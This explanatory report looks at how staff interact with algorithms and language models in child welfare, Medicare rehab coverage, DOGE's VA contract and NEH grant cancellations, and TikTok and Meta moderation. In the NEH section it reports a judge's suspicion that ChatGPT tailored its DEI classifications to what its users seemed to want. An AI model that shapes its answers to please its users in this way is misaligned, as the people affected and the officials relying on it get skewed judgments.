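For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about how the tool worked, even after years of daily use. One screener asked the interviewer what data the tool used. So the staff experimented by reading a family's history, guessing the score and then running the tool to see who was closest. One said they would "gamble on what this score's gonna be". They also talked over surprising results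 together, although the official procedure assigned only one screener and one supervisor to each case.

The staff learned some of the tool's weaknesses this way. A family's score tends to rise each time someone reports it, so two parents who keep reporting each other during a custody fight can look dangerous from the score alone. In one case, the staff overrode a high score because they believed it came from counting a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a family with a low score because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative who was not in the tool's data.

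Supervisors and screeners agreed that the details of the allegation mattered most, but the tool could barely use them. In 2018, at staff's request, the developers added the type of allegation as an input, which the screener picks from a fixed list with entries such as "Neglect" or "Parent/Child Conflict". A family argument might plausibly fit more than one entry, so this was one of the few places where a screener's interpretation could change the score. It gave staff at least a little of the control that Ontario's caseworkers had.

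Kawakami and colleagues do not report that anyone abused this control, but they might well have missed it, since they had only 13 participants, all of whom knew that researchers were present. They regard manipulation of inputs as a real concern in child welfare, and cite earlier fieldwork from *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021).

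GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) found that staff in Allegheny reduced the racial disparities the tool would have produced alone, whether or not they meant to. *AFST Disparities* (2024) compared decisions staff made with and without the tool, and found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home after an investigation. These findings can both be true if staff who use the tool treat families more equally than either the staff or the tool would alone.

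### A randomised trial in Colorado

The Allegheny studies analyze decisions staff had already made. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, instead ran an experiment in a large Colorado county, from November 2020 to March 2022, to test whether giving staff access to a score makes children safer. They randomly assigned families reported to child protection to two groups, and staff could look up a score for families in only one group. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

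About five people, including a supervisor, discussed each report in a morning meeting and had to agree on what to do. They investigated roughly 30% of the families. The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The score relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation.

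Unlike Allegheny's screeners, the Colorado staff knew what went into the score and what it predicted. They had also practised on examples where they should not follow the score. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score even though state law required an investigation. Looking at the score was voluntary, and nobody got into trouble for ignoring it. Staff wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had access to it.

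Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records across the state. They built one index of harm from six kinds of visit that doctors associate with abuse or neglect, including avoidable emergency visits and visits for injuries or drug exposure.

| Outcome | Effect of access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
| Hospital admissions with an injury | 21% lower | 0.068 |
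| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 60% fewer | 0.004 |

The second row means about 34 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 children, from a baseline of 166. That would be a large benefit, but the standard error is 19 per 1,000, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%. The main result is only just statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way they combined them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. Still, all six outcomes moved in the right direction, and other ways of combining them gave similar results. The trial found no clear effect on how often children were reported again or removed from home. On balance the tool probably helped, though the size of the benefit is quite uncertain.

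Staff with access to the score chose different families to investigate at each level of risk, but they did not investigate more families overall, or even more of the families with high scores. When they left a family alone, the children later came to less harm than similar children left alone by staff without the score. Staff with the score found an injured child in about 11% of their investigations, up from 6% without it.

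Their meeting notes hint at why. When staff had the score, they wrote more often about custody, siblings, and whether something was new or had happened before. One plausible explanation is that the score saved them from adding up a long family history, which left more time to think about the new allegation. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes contained words like "unclear".

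The trial also offers some evidence on Allegheny's flag. A rule that forces staff to investigate every family above a certain score makes sense if staff would otherwise miss endangered children in those families. Staff in the Colorado group without scores did miss them. Among children with a score of 20 whom staff did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. In the group whose staff could see the score, it was 0.1 above. Requiring those staff to act on the score would have added little.

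Replacing the staff with the algorithm probably would not have helped either. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would have done no better than under staff who had the score, and more Hispanic and low-income families would have been investigated. Grimon and Mills calculated this rather than testing it in an experiment, because the law did not allow the county to let an algorithm decide.

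Staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate cases involving Black children with below-average scores than cases involving other children with similar scores. The gap roughly disappeared when staff had the tool. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Reviewers held to the predicted day

The American company naviHealth managed nursing home and rehabilitation care for people in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide public health insurance to older and disabled Americans. It is part of UnitedHealth Group, which runs the country's largest health insurer. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care a patient would need by comparing the patient with past ones. Staff then reviewed the patient's progress while the insurer was paying for the care.

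In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had told these staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted, down from 3% previously. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a reviewer who thought a woman with a broken hip needed two days more than predicted could not grant them without missing the target.

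The reviewers still had to judge whether each patient was ready to leave. They could presumably consider facts that were not available to the algorithm, such as a staircase at home or a husband too frail to help. In Allegheny, staff used this kind of knowledge to correct the score. At naviHealth, the target penalised reviewers for using it, although they kept their formal authority.

This target measured agreement with the algorithm, unlike the activity metrics in Gaza and the Netherlands, which measured the amount of work done. If staff end stays on the predicted day, the actual stays will match the predictions almost perfectly, and the algorithm will look extremely accurate. A manager can't tell from those figures whether the patients were ready to go home.

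UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It said the tool is a guide that helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. Like the Israeli army's statement about Lavender, this can be formally true even if the reporting is accurate, because a tool can still determine the outcome if the people who make the decisions can lose their jobs for disagreeing with it.

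Families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the predictions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of their claims but let them sue for breach of contract, partly because the plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. That claim therefore depends on whether those people had real authority. The ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true.

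The families also claim in their lawsuit that nH Predict is wrong more than 90% of the time, but their evidence doesn't show this. Patients who appealed against a refusal won in over 90% of cases, yet by the families' own account only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 1,000 refusals, that would be two appeals, probably from people with unusually strong cases or determined relatives. The other 998 refusals might be mostly right or mostly wrong. Because so few patients appeal, appeals could not be relied on to correct a reviewer's mistake.

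### Overrides as a limited budget

At naviHealth, each departure from the prediction used up part of a small allowance. In Allegheny, dropping a flagged case took some of a supervisor's time and perhaps patience. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) treats these limits on overrides as a general feature of frontline work. In its model, a caseworker has a fixed number of overrides over a series of cases and must decide which cases to use them on.

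The simplest version has two households and one place in good housing. The default rule gives the place to the needier household. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and the caseworker can override the rule and give that household the place. The gain from an override is the extra benefit. If the default is the best choice, the gain is zero.

Write V(τ, k) for the total benefit that the caseworker can expect with τ cases to come and k overrides left. With τ cases left, including the current one, the best policy is to override whenever the gain is at least

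V(τ−1, k) − V(τ−1, k−1)

which is what the same override would be worth if the caseworker saved it. With two cases and one override left, this is simply the average gain to expect from the last case.

When a caseworker should use the override depends heavily on how much the gain varies between cases. Suppose the default is wrong half the time. In one office, overriding a wrong default is always worth 6 points. In another, it is worth 1 point nine times out of ten and 51 points the tenth time, which also averages 6. In both offices, an override saved for the last case has an expected gain of 3 points. In the first office, the caseworker should override the first time the default is wrong. In the second, the caseworker should usually let a wrong decision stand and save the override in case the next family is in real danger.

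If every gain in both offices were ten times larger, the caseworkers would make the same choices, because the value of saving an override would grow equally. Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this for a wide range of distributions. Higher stakes alone should therefore not make a caseworker override more often. A caseworker should wait when large gains are rare and very large, and use overrides early when gains are fairly even.

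The researchers compared the model with records from homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. These caseworkers had no scoring tool. The researchers inferred the usual rule from the placements with a short decision tree and counted each exception as an override.

The frequency of exceptions varied with the supply of places and the time of the week and year. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter against the usual rule fell by 19%. The odds of an exception were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower at weekends. They were also higher in October, when the federal budget year starts, than in most other months.

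The model predicts this if gains are fairly even, but one would also expect it without any budget. Households with complicated problems may wait over the weekend for a full team, which would make Monday's cases different. The paper acknowledges that its data can't separate the two explanations. Nobody in St. Louis was departing from an actual recommendation, so some of the "overrides" may also be ordinary decisions that a short decision tree was too crude to predict.

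The naviHealth target is more like the budget in the model, at least if it applied to a reviewer's patients as a group. A reviewer with 100 patients and an average predicted stay of 20 days would have 2,000 predicted days, and 20 days to spare. One patient who needed three extra weeks would use up more than that margin, unless others went home early. A careful reviewer might therefore refuse one patient two extra days in January in case another needed ten in March.

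## US grants and contracts: prompts written by junior staff

In March 2025, staff at the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) typed instructions that a language model applied to thousands of contracts and grants, whereas what an Ontario caseworker typed into a form could change one family's benefit at a time. President Donald Trump had set up DOGE in January to cut costs, and Elon Musk was running it at the time. One DOGE engineer wrote a prompt to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, could do without. Another employee asked ChatGPT which humanities grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

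An executive order of 26 February gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants and to end them "where appropriate" to cut spending, promote efficiency and advance the administration's policies. Someone else had to work out how those criteria applied to individual contracts, such as one for a hospital's internet connection.

### How the VA prompt defined an expendable contract

Sahil Lavingia had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer, but none in health care or government. He started at the VA on 17 March and wrote the first version of his tool the next day, partly with AI. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and the contracts it flagged, and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement. All of them considered the tool flawed.

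Lavingia said that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. The VA puts the number at 76,000. At half an hour each, those would take 38,000 hours, or about 240 people working full-time for a month. The VA had nearly 500,000 employees, so a manual review would have been expensive but probably possible, although a new engineer could hardly have ordered one.

Lavingia's program gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words, which mostly contain summary information. He said he had to use an older OpenAI model that the VA was already paying for. The model first extracted details such as the supplier and the value. It then classified the contract as "munchable", his word for expendable, or not.

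Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes the full prompt. The prompt defines an expendable contract mainly by how far it is from patient care. It tells the model to keep contracts at Level 0, which covers direct care such as a bedside nurse, and Level 1, which covers necessary consultants whose work the VA could not take over. The model must flag anything "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and any service that the VA's own employees could easily provide.

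ProPublica found that these two criteria carried the most weight. In a third of cases, the model's reason was that VA staff could do the work themselves. But the prompt didn't mention that the VA had a hiring freeze, which Lavingia himself pointed out, or that the administration wanted to cut about 80,000 of the VA's jobs.

Some of the errors came from the definition. The model followed its instructions reasonably well when it flagged internet service for VA offices, which is several layers away from patient care, but a modern hospital can't work without internet service. In other cases the model didn't follow its instructions, and flagged many audits and compliance reviews as "soft services" even though Lavingia had exempted them.

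A contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, shows how the two kinds of error could combine. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices, and the prompt exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment. But the model had written "Not found" for every detail of the contract, so it classed the work as administrative by default and flagged the contract. Lavingia had told the model to write "Not found" when it couldn't find a detail, but not what to do when it found none. An instruction to pass such contracts to a person would have been an easy fix.

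The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The correct values were available in public databases. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors.

Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing earlier results. He added three "clarifications" that told the model to flag more contracts, such as those for backup administrative staff. He thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that the tool was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found no clarification that corrected a false positive. If people report only the contracts a tool misses, each revision tends to add flags, however many of them are wrong.

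### Who reviewed the flags

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. By June 2025 the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and ProPublica could match at least two dozen of them to the list. The VA had therefore cancelled roughly 1% to 30% of the flagged contracts. The upper figure assumes that every cancelled contract was on the list. VA staff had either rejected most of the flags or not finished reviewing them. One cancelled contract was for maintaining a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments.

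Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and that people made every decision to cancel. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent".

VA employees gave a less reassuring account. Many said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one email limited them to 255 characters. It is unclear whether the people who reviewed his list had more time. Three senators later asked a federal watchdog to investigate the cancellations and, ProPublica reported, complained that the administration continued to "stonewall" requests for details.

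The available evidence supports Lavingia's claim that his prompt did not cancel contracts by itself, but it determined which 2,000 contracts somebody would have to defend. A reviewer who had only a few minutes for each might well have relied on the reason the model generated, but nobody outside the VA can say how often that happened.

### One question about 1,162 grants

Lavingia also told the model to flag contracts related to DEI, without defining the term. This made little difference, because the first pages of a contract rarely mention the subject. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a connection to DEI, again undefined, was the main official reason for ending more than 1,000 grants.

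The NEH is a federal agency that funds books, archives, museums and films. Outside experts, agency staff and a national council review each application before the chair decides. Under the law that created the agency, its purposes include supporting work on the culture of minority communities. Two groups of scholars and writers sued over the cancellations. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge who decided the case, gives a detailed account drawn from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

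On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants "to the maximum extent allowed by law". The American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out that the order did not define DEI. NEH staff responded to the order by rating every grant since January 2021 as low, medium, high or "N/A" for its connection with the subjects of Trump's orders. The acting chair later testified that the ratings were meant to identify grants for possible termination, but they did not end any grants by themselves.

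On 12 March, the agency's chair left at Trump's direction, according to TribLive. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE arrived the same day. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked with grants or in the humanities. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

Fox then submitted 1,162 short descriptions to ChatGPT. According to the exhibit list published by ACLS (2026), one of the groups that sued, he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond "factually" in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no. He gave no definition of DEI and later said he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications. If NEH staff had already flagged a grant as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology,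 Fox simply marked it as DEI.

One of the 1,162 grants was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, a mass killing of Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War.

| Stage | Question or answer | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Order, January 2025 | End DEI grants (no definition) | Trump |
| Agency review | How closely is each grant connected with DEI? | NEH staff |
| Prompt, March 2025 | Does it "relate at all to DEI"? | Fox |
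| Reply | Yes: the event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" | ChatGPT |
| Testimony, January 2026 | Yes: "It's focused on a singular race" | Fox |

Fox's question was much broader than it needed to be. Trump's order had also asked agencies to list grantees with funding to "provide or advance" DEI programs. A film about a massacre does neither in any ordinary sense, but it is easy to argue that it relates to DEI in some way. Even a book attacking diversity training would relate to DEI. The words "at all" had much the same effect as setting a threshold close to zero, though officers in Gaza set theirs as an explicit number.

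Some of ChatGPT's answers would be wrong under almost any definition of DEI. It classed an edition of ancient Roman laws as DEI because the project "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts, reasoning that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT fitted its answers and reasons to what its users seemed to want. This is plausible, but no experiment in the case tested it. A better model might have avoided these mistakes and still classed the Colfax film as DEI.

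### Notices in the chair's name

Michael McDonald, the acting chair, was also the agency's general counsel, so he was well placed to notice that the law required the NEH to fund some of the subjects Fox was screening out. But he did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons on the lists he received. He testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers showed him the Colfax grant, he said it did not involve DEI.

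He had objected to some of the cancellations at the time. On 1 April he told Fox by email that if the stated reason for a grant showed no DEI component, there was "no justification" for cancelling it, but added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

The day before, Fox had written to McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that no such pressure had come from the White House or the budget office, and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

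From 1 to 3 April, DOGE sent the termination notices from an address outside the agency's official channels. McDonald had allowed the use of his name, but DOGE staff wrote the letters and typed his signature. McMahon counts about 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists, with more than $100 million at stake. DOGE spared only about 40 grants from the Biden years, including work on the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

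McDonald had the formal authority, but Fox and Cavanaugh had the real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority comes from better information, but Fox knew far less about the grants than McDonald did. He probably prevailed because he seemed to speak for the president, who had just removed McDonald's predecessor. Fox was officially a senior adviser at another agency, so "junior" describes his experience better than his position.

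The written record hid how the choice was made. One version of the notice did not mention DEI and instead cited a different executive order, about shrinking the bureaucracy. It also claimed that the grant failed to comply with its terms, although DOGE had not checked whether any recipient had broken them. In court, the government first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants were selected. The prompt came to light only after McMahon ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more documents.

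When an agency adopts a written definition of DEI, its lawyers and the public can object to it. Fox's question served as a definition, but it was in a spreadsheet that few people saw. McDonald objected to some of the results without success, so letting him review the wording would have helped only if he could also have rejected it.

### Did the model only sort?

The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decisions and that the cancellations lawfully carried out the president's orders. It also suggested that any classification of grants by viewpoint came from ChatGPT. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

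McMahon rejected this. Fox had chosen the tool and written the question, and the government could not name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with its answer. In his testimony, Fox defended ChatGPT's answers about the Colfax film and about a project on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

There is better evidence for a more modest version of the government's argument, that politics decided the outcome and ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons. McMahon found that DOGE ended 1,057 grants because of a supposed connection with DEI, which leaves about 420 others on the lists. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE could not keep a grant related to DEI, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to end a grant, though a no offered little protection. On his first day at the agency, Cavanaugh had sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years, with a note that the government could presumably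 claw back the remaining money. McDonald understood the aim to be a "clean slate". The Colfax film would probably have lost its grant even if ChatGPT had answered no.

It is less clear how much of this came from senior officials. Trump's orders set the direction, and DOGE recruited people to cut what Cavanaugh called "useless small agencies". But the orders did not name these grants or require the NEH to cancel nearly all of them, and McMahon cites no instruction from the White House to do so. Another NEH official, Adam Wolfson, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh extended the review from DEI to anything that did not fit the administration's priorities. According to Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive*, which relays another journalist's account of Fox's testimony, nobody told Fox to use a language model. DOGE endorsed the result afterwards, announcing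 savings of $163 million in May 2025.

The agency's leaders may also have had slightly more influence than McMahon describes. ACLS says that McDonald and Wolfson made the spreadsheet of grants to keep, which suggests that DOGE accepted at least some of their proposals. McMahon stresses that McDonald could not explain under questioning why particular grants were on the list. Either way, the list covered only about 3% of the grants.

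Most likely, the president chose the target, two inexperienced appointees chose how broadly to define it, and ChatGPT wrote most of the explanations. The prompt mattered most while the two men were looking only for DEI grants. Once they decided to cancel almost everything, its wording affected the stated reasons more than which grants were cancelled.

### The ruling

In 2025, McMahon temporarily blocked the cancellations because she thought the grantees would probably win their free speech claim. She did not yet think they had shown that DOGE had exceeded its powers, but the emails and testimony changed her mind. On 7 May 2026, she ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also declared that DOGE officials had no legal authority "to identify, select, or direct the termination" of the grants,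 according to the Washington Examiner's *Federal judge ruled DOGE grant cuts violated First and Fifth Amendments*.

Better prompts would not have made the cancellations lawful. Even if Fox had defined DEI carefully and read every application, he would have lacked the authority to end the grants. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether the classifications were coherent, because DOGE had set out to eliminate grants for ideas it disliked. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants, within the law.

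The judge did not decide whether the process was also "arbitrary and capricious", the usual legal objection to a badly reasoned government decision, because recent Supreme Court orders had left it unclear whether her court could hear that claim. The case therefore doesn't settle whether an agency with proper authority and a lawful criterion may rely on a one-line prompt.

The Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* reports that it was unclear just after the ruling whether the government would appeal. The Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) reports that the order permanently bars the government from giving effect to the cancellations and that the NEH has begun to restore the grants.

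## TikTok and Meta: staff who boost, exempt and approve

Fox's one-line prompt became public only after a lawsuit and a court order. Staff at social media companies make similar choices about what billions of people see, and outsiders have mostly learned about those choices from leaked documents. An employee at TikTok could pick a video and decide how many views it would get, and one at Facebook could stop the company's software from automatically deleting a footballer's posts by adding him to a list.

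### TikTok's heating button

TikTok's main screen is the "For You" feed, where an algorithm picks videos for each user based on what that user seems to like. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* revealed that staff could also push videos into the feed by hand, which they called heating. An employee chose the video and the number of views it should get, and the system found the viewers. One internal document, quoted by Deseret News, defines heating as boosting videos "to achieve a certain number of video views". Forbes based its report on internal documents and six current or former employees of TikTok or its Chinese parent company, ByteDance.

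An internal guide called the MINT Heating Playbook put heated videos at around 1–2% of all daily views, according to CommsRoom. A TikTok spokesperson said promoted content made up only about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, according to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023).

Both figures may be right, because one is a share of views and the other is a share of videos. If they cover the same countries and dates, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video (1% to 2% of views ÷ 0.002% of videos). But if TikTok counted every appearance of a video in somebody's feed, its figure is nearly a share of views too, and the two are hard to reconcile.

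TikTok said it used heating to "introduce celebrities and emerging creators", according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Staff Can Decide What Goes Viral*. It also said only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion in that country. But TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports that ByteDance employees and contractors had a say in what to promote. Perhaps many people suggested videos and a few approved them. If so, the approvers had formal authority, but their real authority depended on how often they rejected suggestions.

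Staff also used the button for personal interests, according to *TikTok Apparently Has A Secret ‘Heating’ Button To Make Any Video Viral* (Leow, 2023). This misuse is hard to spot. TikTok wanted staff to promote emerging creators, so an employee who heats a friend's cooking videos seems to be doing the job, unless someone asks why the employee picked that creator. Nobody is likely to complain either, because the friend's extra views come from thousands of other creators, who each lose a few and have no way of noticing.

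Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that disclosing where and how TikTok uses heating "would be a first step". eMarketer asked whether TikTok could label heated videos as platforms label sponsored ones. The US government was more worried about ByteDance's ties to China, and TikTok was negotiating with CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Business Insider describes a proposal under which only vetted staff in TikTok's US Data Security unit could have heated videos in the United States, and CFIUS and outside monitors could have audited their choices. Such audits might have caught staff boosting videos to help friends or Beijing, but viewers still wouldn't have known which videos staff had boosted.

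### The accounts on Facebook's list

Facebook's list, called cross-check, was a response to mistakes in moderation. The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, began studying the list in 2021. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was then making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules on posts. The board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes a day. Most of these mistakes hurt people with few followers, but a wrongly deleted post by a president or a pop star makes the news. So when Meta found that a post from a listed account broke its rules, it left the post up until someone had reviewed it again.

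According to disclosures by former employee Frances Haugen, described in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*, the programme grew to cover millions of accounts and allowed billions of views of posts that Meta would otherwise have removed. Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program* quotes a confidential internal Facebook review from 2019, which found widespread favouritism, called it "not publicly defensible" and stated that "these people can violate our standards without any consequences". Facebook later told the Oversight Board that cross-check applied only to a "small number of decisions", then admitted to the board that it should not have said so.

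The board published its findings in December 2022. On average, Meta took more than five days to decide on a listed user's post, and the post stayed visible while it was likely to spread fastest. Reviewers of these posts could apply all of Meta's rules, including exceptions that depend on context, whereas ordinary users' posts were much less likely to reach such reviewers. Meta could not show the board that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than others. Business partners and government leaders had a clear route onto the list, but journalists and civil society groups did not. The board concluded that the programme seemed to serve business concerns more directly than human rights.

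According to the Oversight Board, any employee could ask Meta to add an account to the list, but after September 2020 only a designated group could add one. Before then, apparently more staff could. Even well-intentioned staff had more reason to add names than to remove them. If Meta wrongly deletes a film star's post, the star's agent phones someone at Meta, whereas a stranger harassed in a post by the star fills in a form. Dutch tax officials also added names to a list without much evidence, but their mistakes harmed the people on the list, while mistakes on Facebook's list harmed other people.

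Meta's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) lists the company's reforms, which include formal criteria, fewer employees who can add names to the list, a process for removing names, and annual reviews. The board called for further changes in 32 recommendations. Meta replied to each, and several of the replies concern who may put an account on the list.

| The board's recommendation | Meta's reply |
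|---|---|
| Separate public-interest accounts from business ones | Yes, where possible |
| Publish clear criteria | Publishes the categories, but not the detailed criteria |
| Let users apply | No, because people would abuse the process |
| Have independent specialists judge who qualifies | Operations staff judge three of six categories, and the legal and partnerships teams judge the rest |
| Have more than one employee approve each addition | No, but yearly audits and regular quality checks |

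Meta labelled its response to the last recommendation "Implementing in Part", although it had declined to require a second approver. It argued that another approval would divert staff from urgent cases and that teams sometimes have to protect an account quickly. That argument is reasonable for a reporter whose posts from a war zone keep disappearing, but much weaker for a sports brand. Meta could have let urgent additions expire after a week unless a second employee confirmed them, whereas a yearly audit might not find a bad entry until eleven months after someone made it.

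### Meta's thresholds

Cross-check changed the treatment of one account at a time. Meta can also change how its filters treat everyone in a region by altering a single number. Hateful comments surged on Instagram after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises The Wall Street Journal's account of Meta's response. Meta's filters had acted on comments that the software rated at least 80% likely to break the rules, and Meta lowered this threshold to 40% in the region. That worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories, so Meta lowered the threshold there to 25%.

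As with Lavender in Gaza, lowering the threshold brings in weaker cases. If the scores are accurate, a comment that scores 25% is three times as likely to be harmless as to break the rules, but Meta hid such comments if the author was Palestinian.

Meta said that more Palestinian comments broke its rules. That alone doesn't justify a different threshold, because an accurate filter would already have hidden more comments there at 40%. A better argument would be that the software scored abusive Palestinian comments too low, perhaps because it was worse at reading the local Arabic. A score of 25% there might then have meant the same as 40% elsewhere. Meta could have tested this by having people read a few hundred comments that scored between 25% and 40%.

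Managers, not moderators, made this decision. Other employees, who had no control over the number, learned of it and objected in an internal forum. One wrote, "What we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed at the moment."

According to an Oversight Board decision that CYRILLA reproduces, Meta intended the changes to its confidence thresholds to be temporary but had not restored the old levels by 11 December 2023. Meta did limit one effect of removing too much by withholding the usual "strike" when its systems deleted a post for matching a video in a bank of banned material. Repeated deletions of this kind would therefore not lock someone out of their account.

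Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed 1,050 cases of online censorship from over 60 countries and accused Meta of suppressing support for Palestinians. The organisation acknowledged that its cases might not be representative. Many also came from places where the 25% threshold did not apply, so they are weak evidence about that threshold.

In January 2025, Meta did the opposite and raised the level of confidence its systems needed before removing a post. This meant fewer wrongful removals but more harmful posts left up, and people could debate that tradeoff because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had announced the change publicly. Meta (2026) later called the results of its changes positive and said that it now concentrates its automatic searches on illegal and severe material such as terrorism and fraud. People senior to the post reviewers made both decisions, but the 2023 change became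 public through documents that a newspaper had obtained.

Meta has documented at least one threshold change much more carefully, for its own program code, recording the old value, the new value and what happened next. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that can approve code changes automatically if their risk score is low enough. Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, and the share of changes that RADAR approved rose to about 60%. Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Part of that gap is inevitable because RADAR is meant to handle the safest changes. The incident rate for changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles would be a better test of the new threshold.

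### Product teams that describe their own risks

Meta's engineers also have more say over the risks of new features. Until 2025, a team could not launch a change to Instagram or WhatsApp until human reviewers had approved it. The reviewers assessed whether the change could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported on internal documents showing that Meta would automate up to 90% of these assessments.

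Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision lists the risks and what the team must do about them, and the team itself verifies that it has done so before launch. People no longer review projects by default. The product team decides whether to request a human review, for example if the risk is new or the team wants more feedback.

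Suppose a team builds a feature that suggests nearby users to each other. The questionnaire asks whether the feature collects new location data, and the engineer answers no, because the app already collects it. He also answers no when asked whether the feature targets minors, because it is for everyone. The AI system may then classify the change as routine, while a human reviewer might have immediately asked whether a stranger could use the feature to find a 14-year-old. The engineer has honestly described the product as he sees it, and his answers have largely determined how closely anyone will review it.

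Ontario's caseworkers had similar control when they chose between entering "couple" and "flatmates", but they were deciding about someone else, while Meta's product teams describe their own work. Meta also evaluates those teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to prioritize privacy. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks.

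Meta replied that it automates only "low-risk decisions", keeps human experts for "novel and complex issues", and audits the automated decisions. But NPR's documents showed that the company was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. The audits could be a safeguard if the auditors examine the finished product. If they read only the questionnaire, they can check whether the AI system responded correctly to the answers it got, but not whether those answers were accurate.

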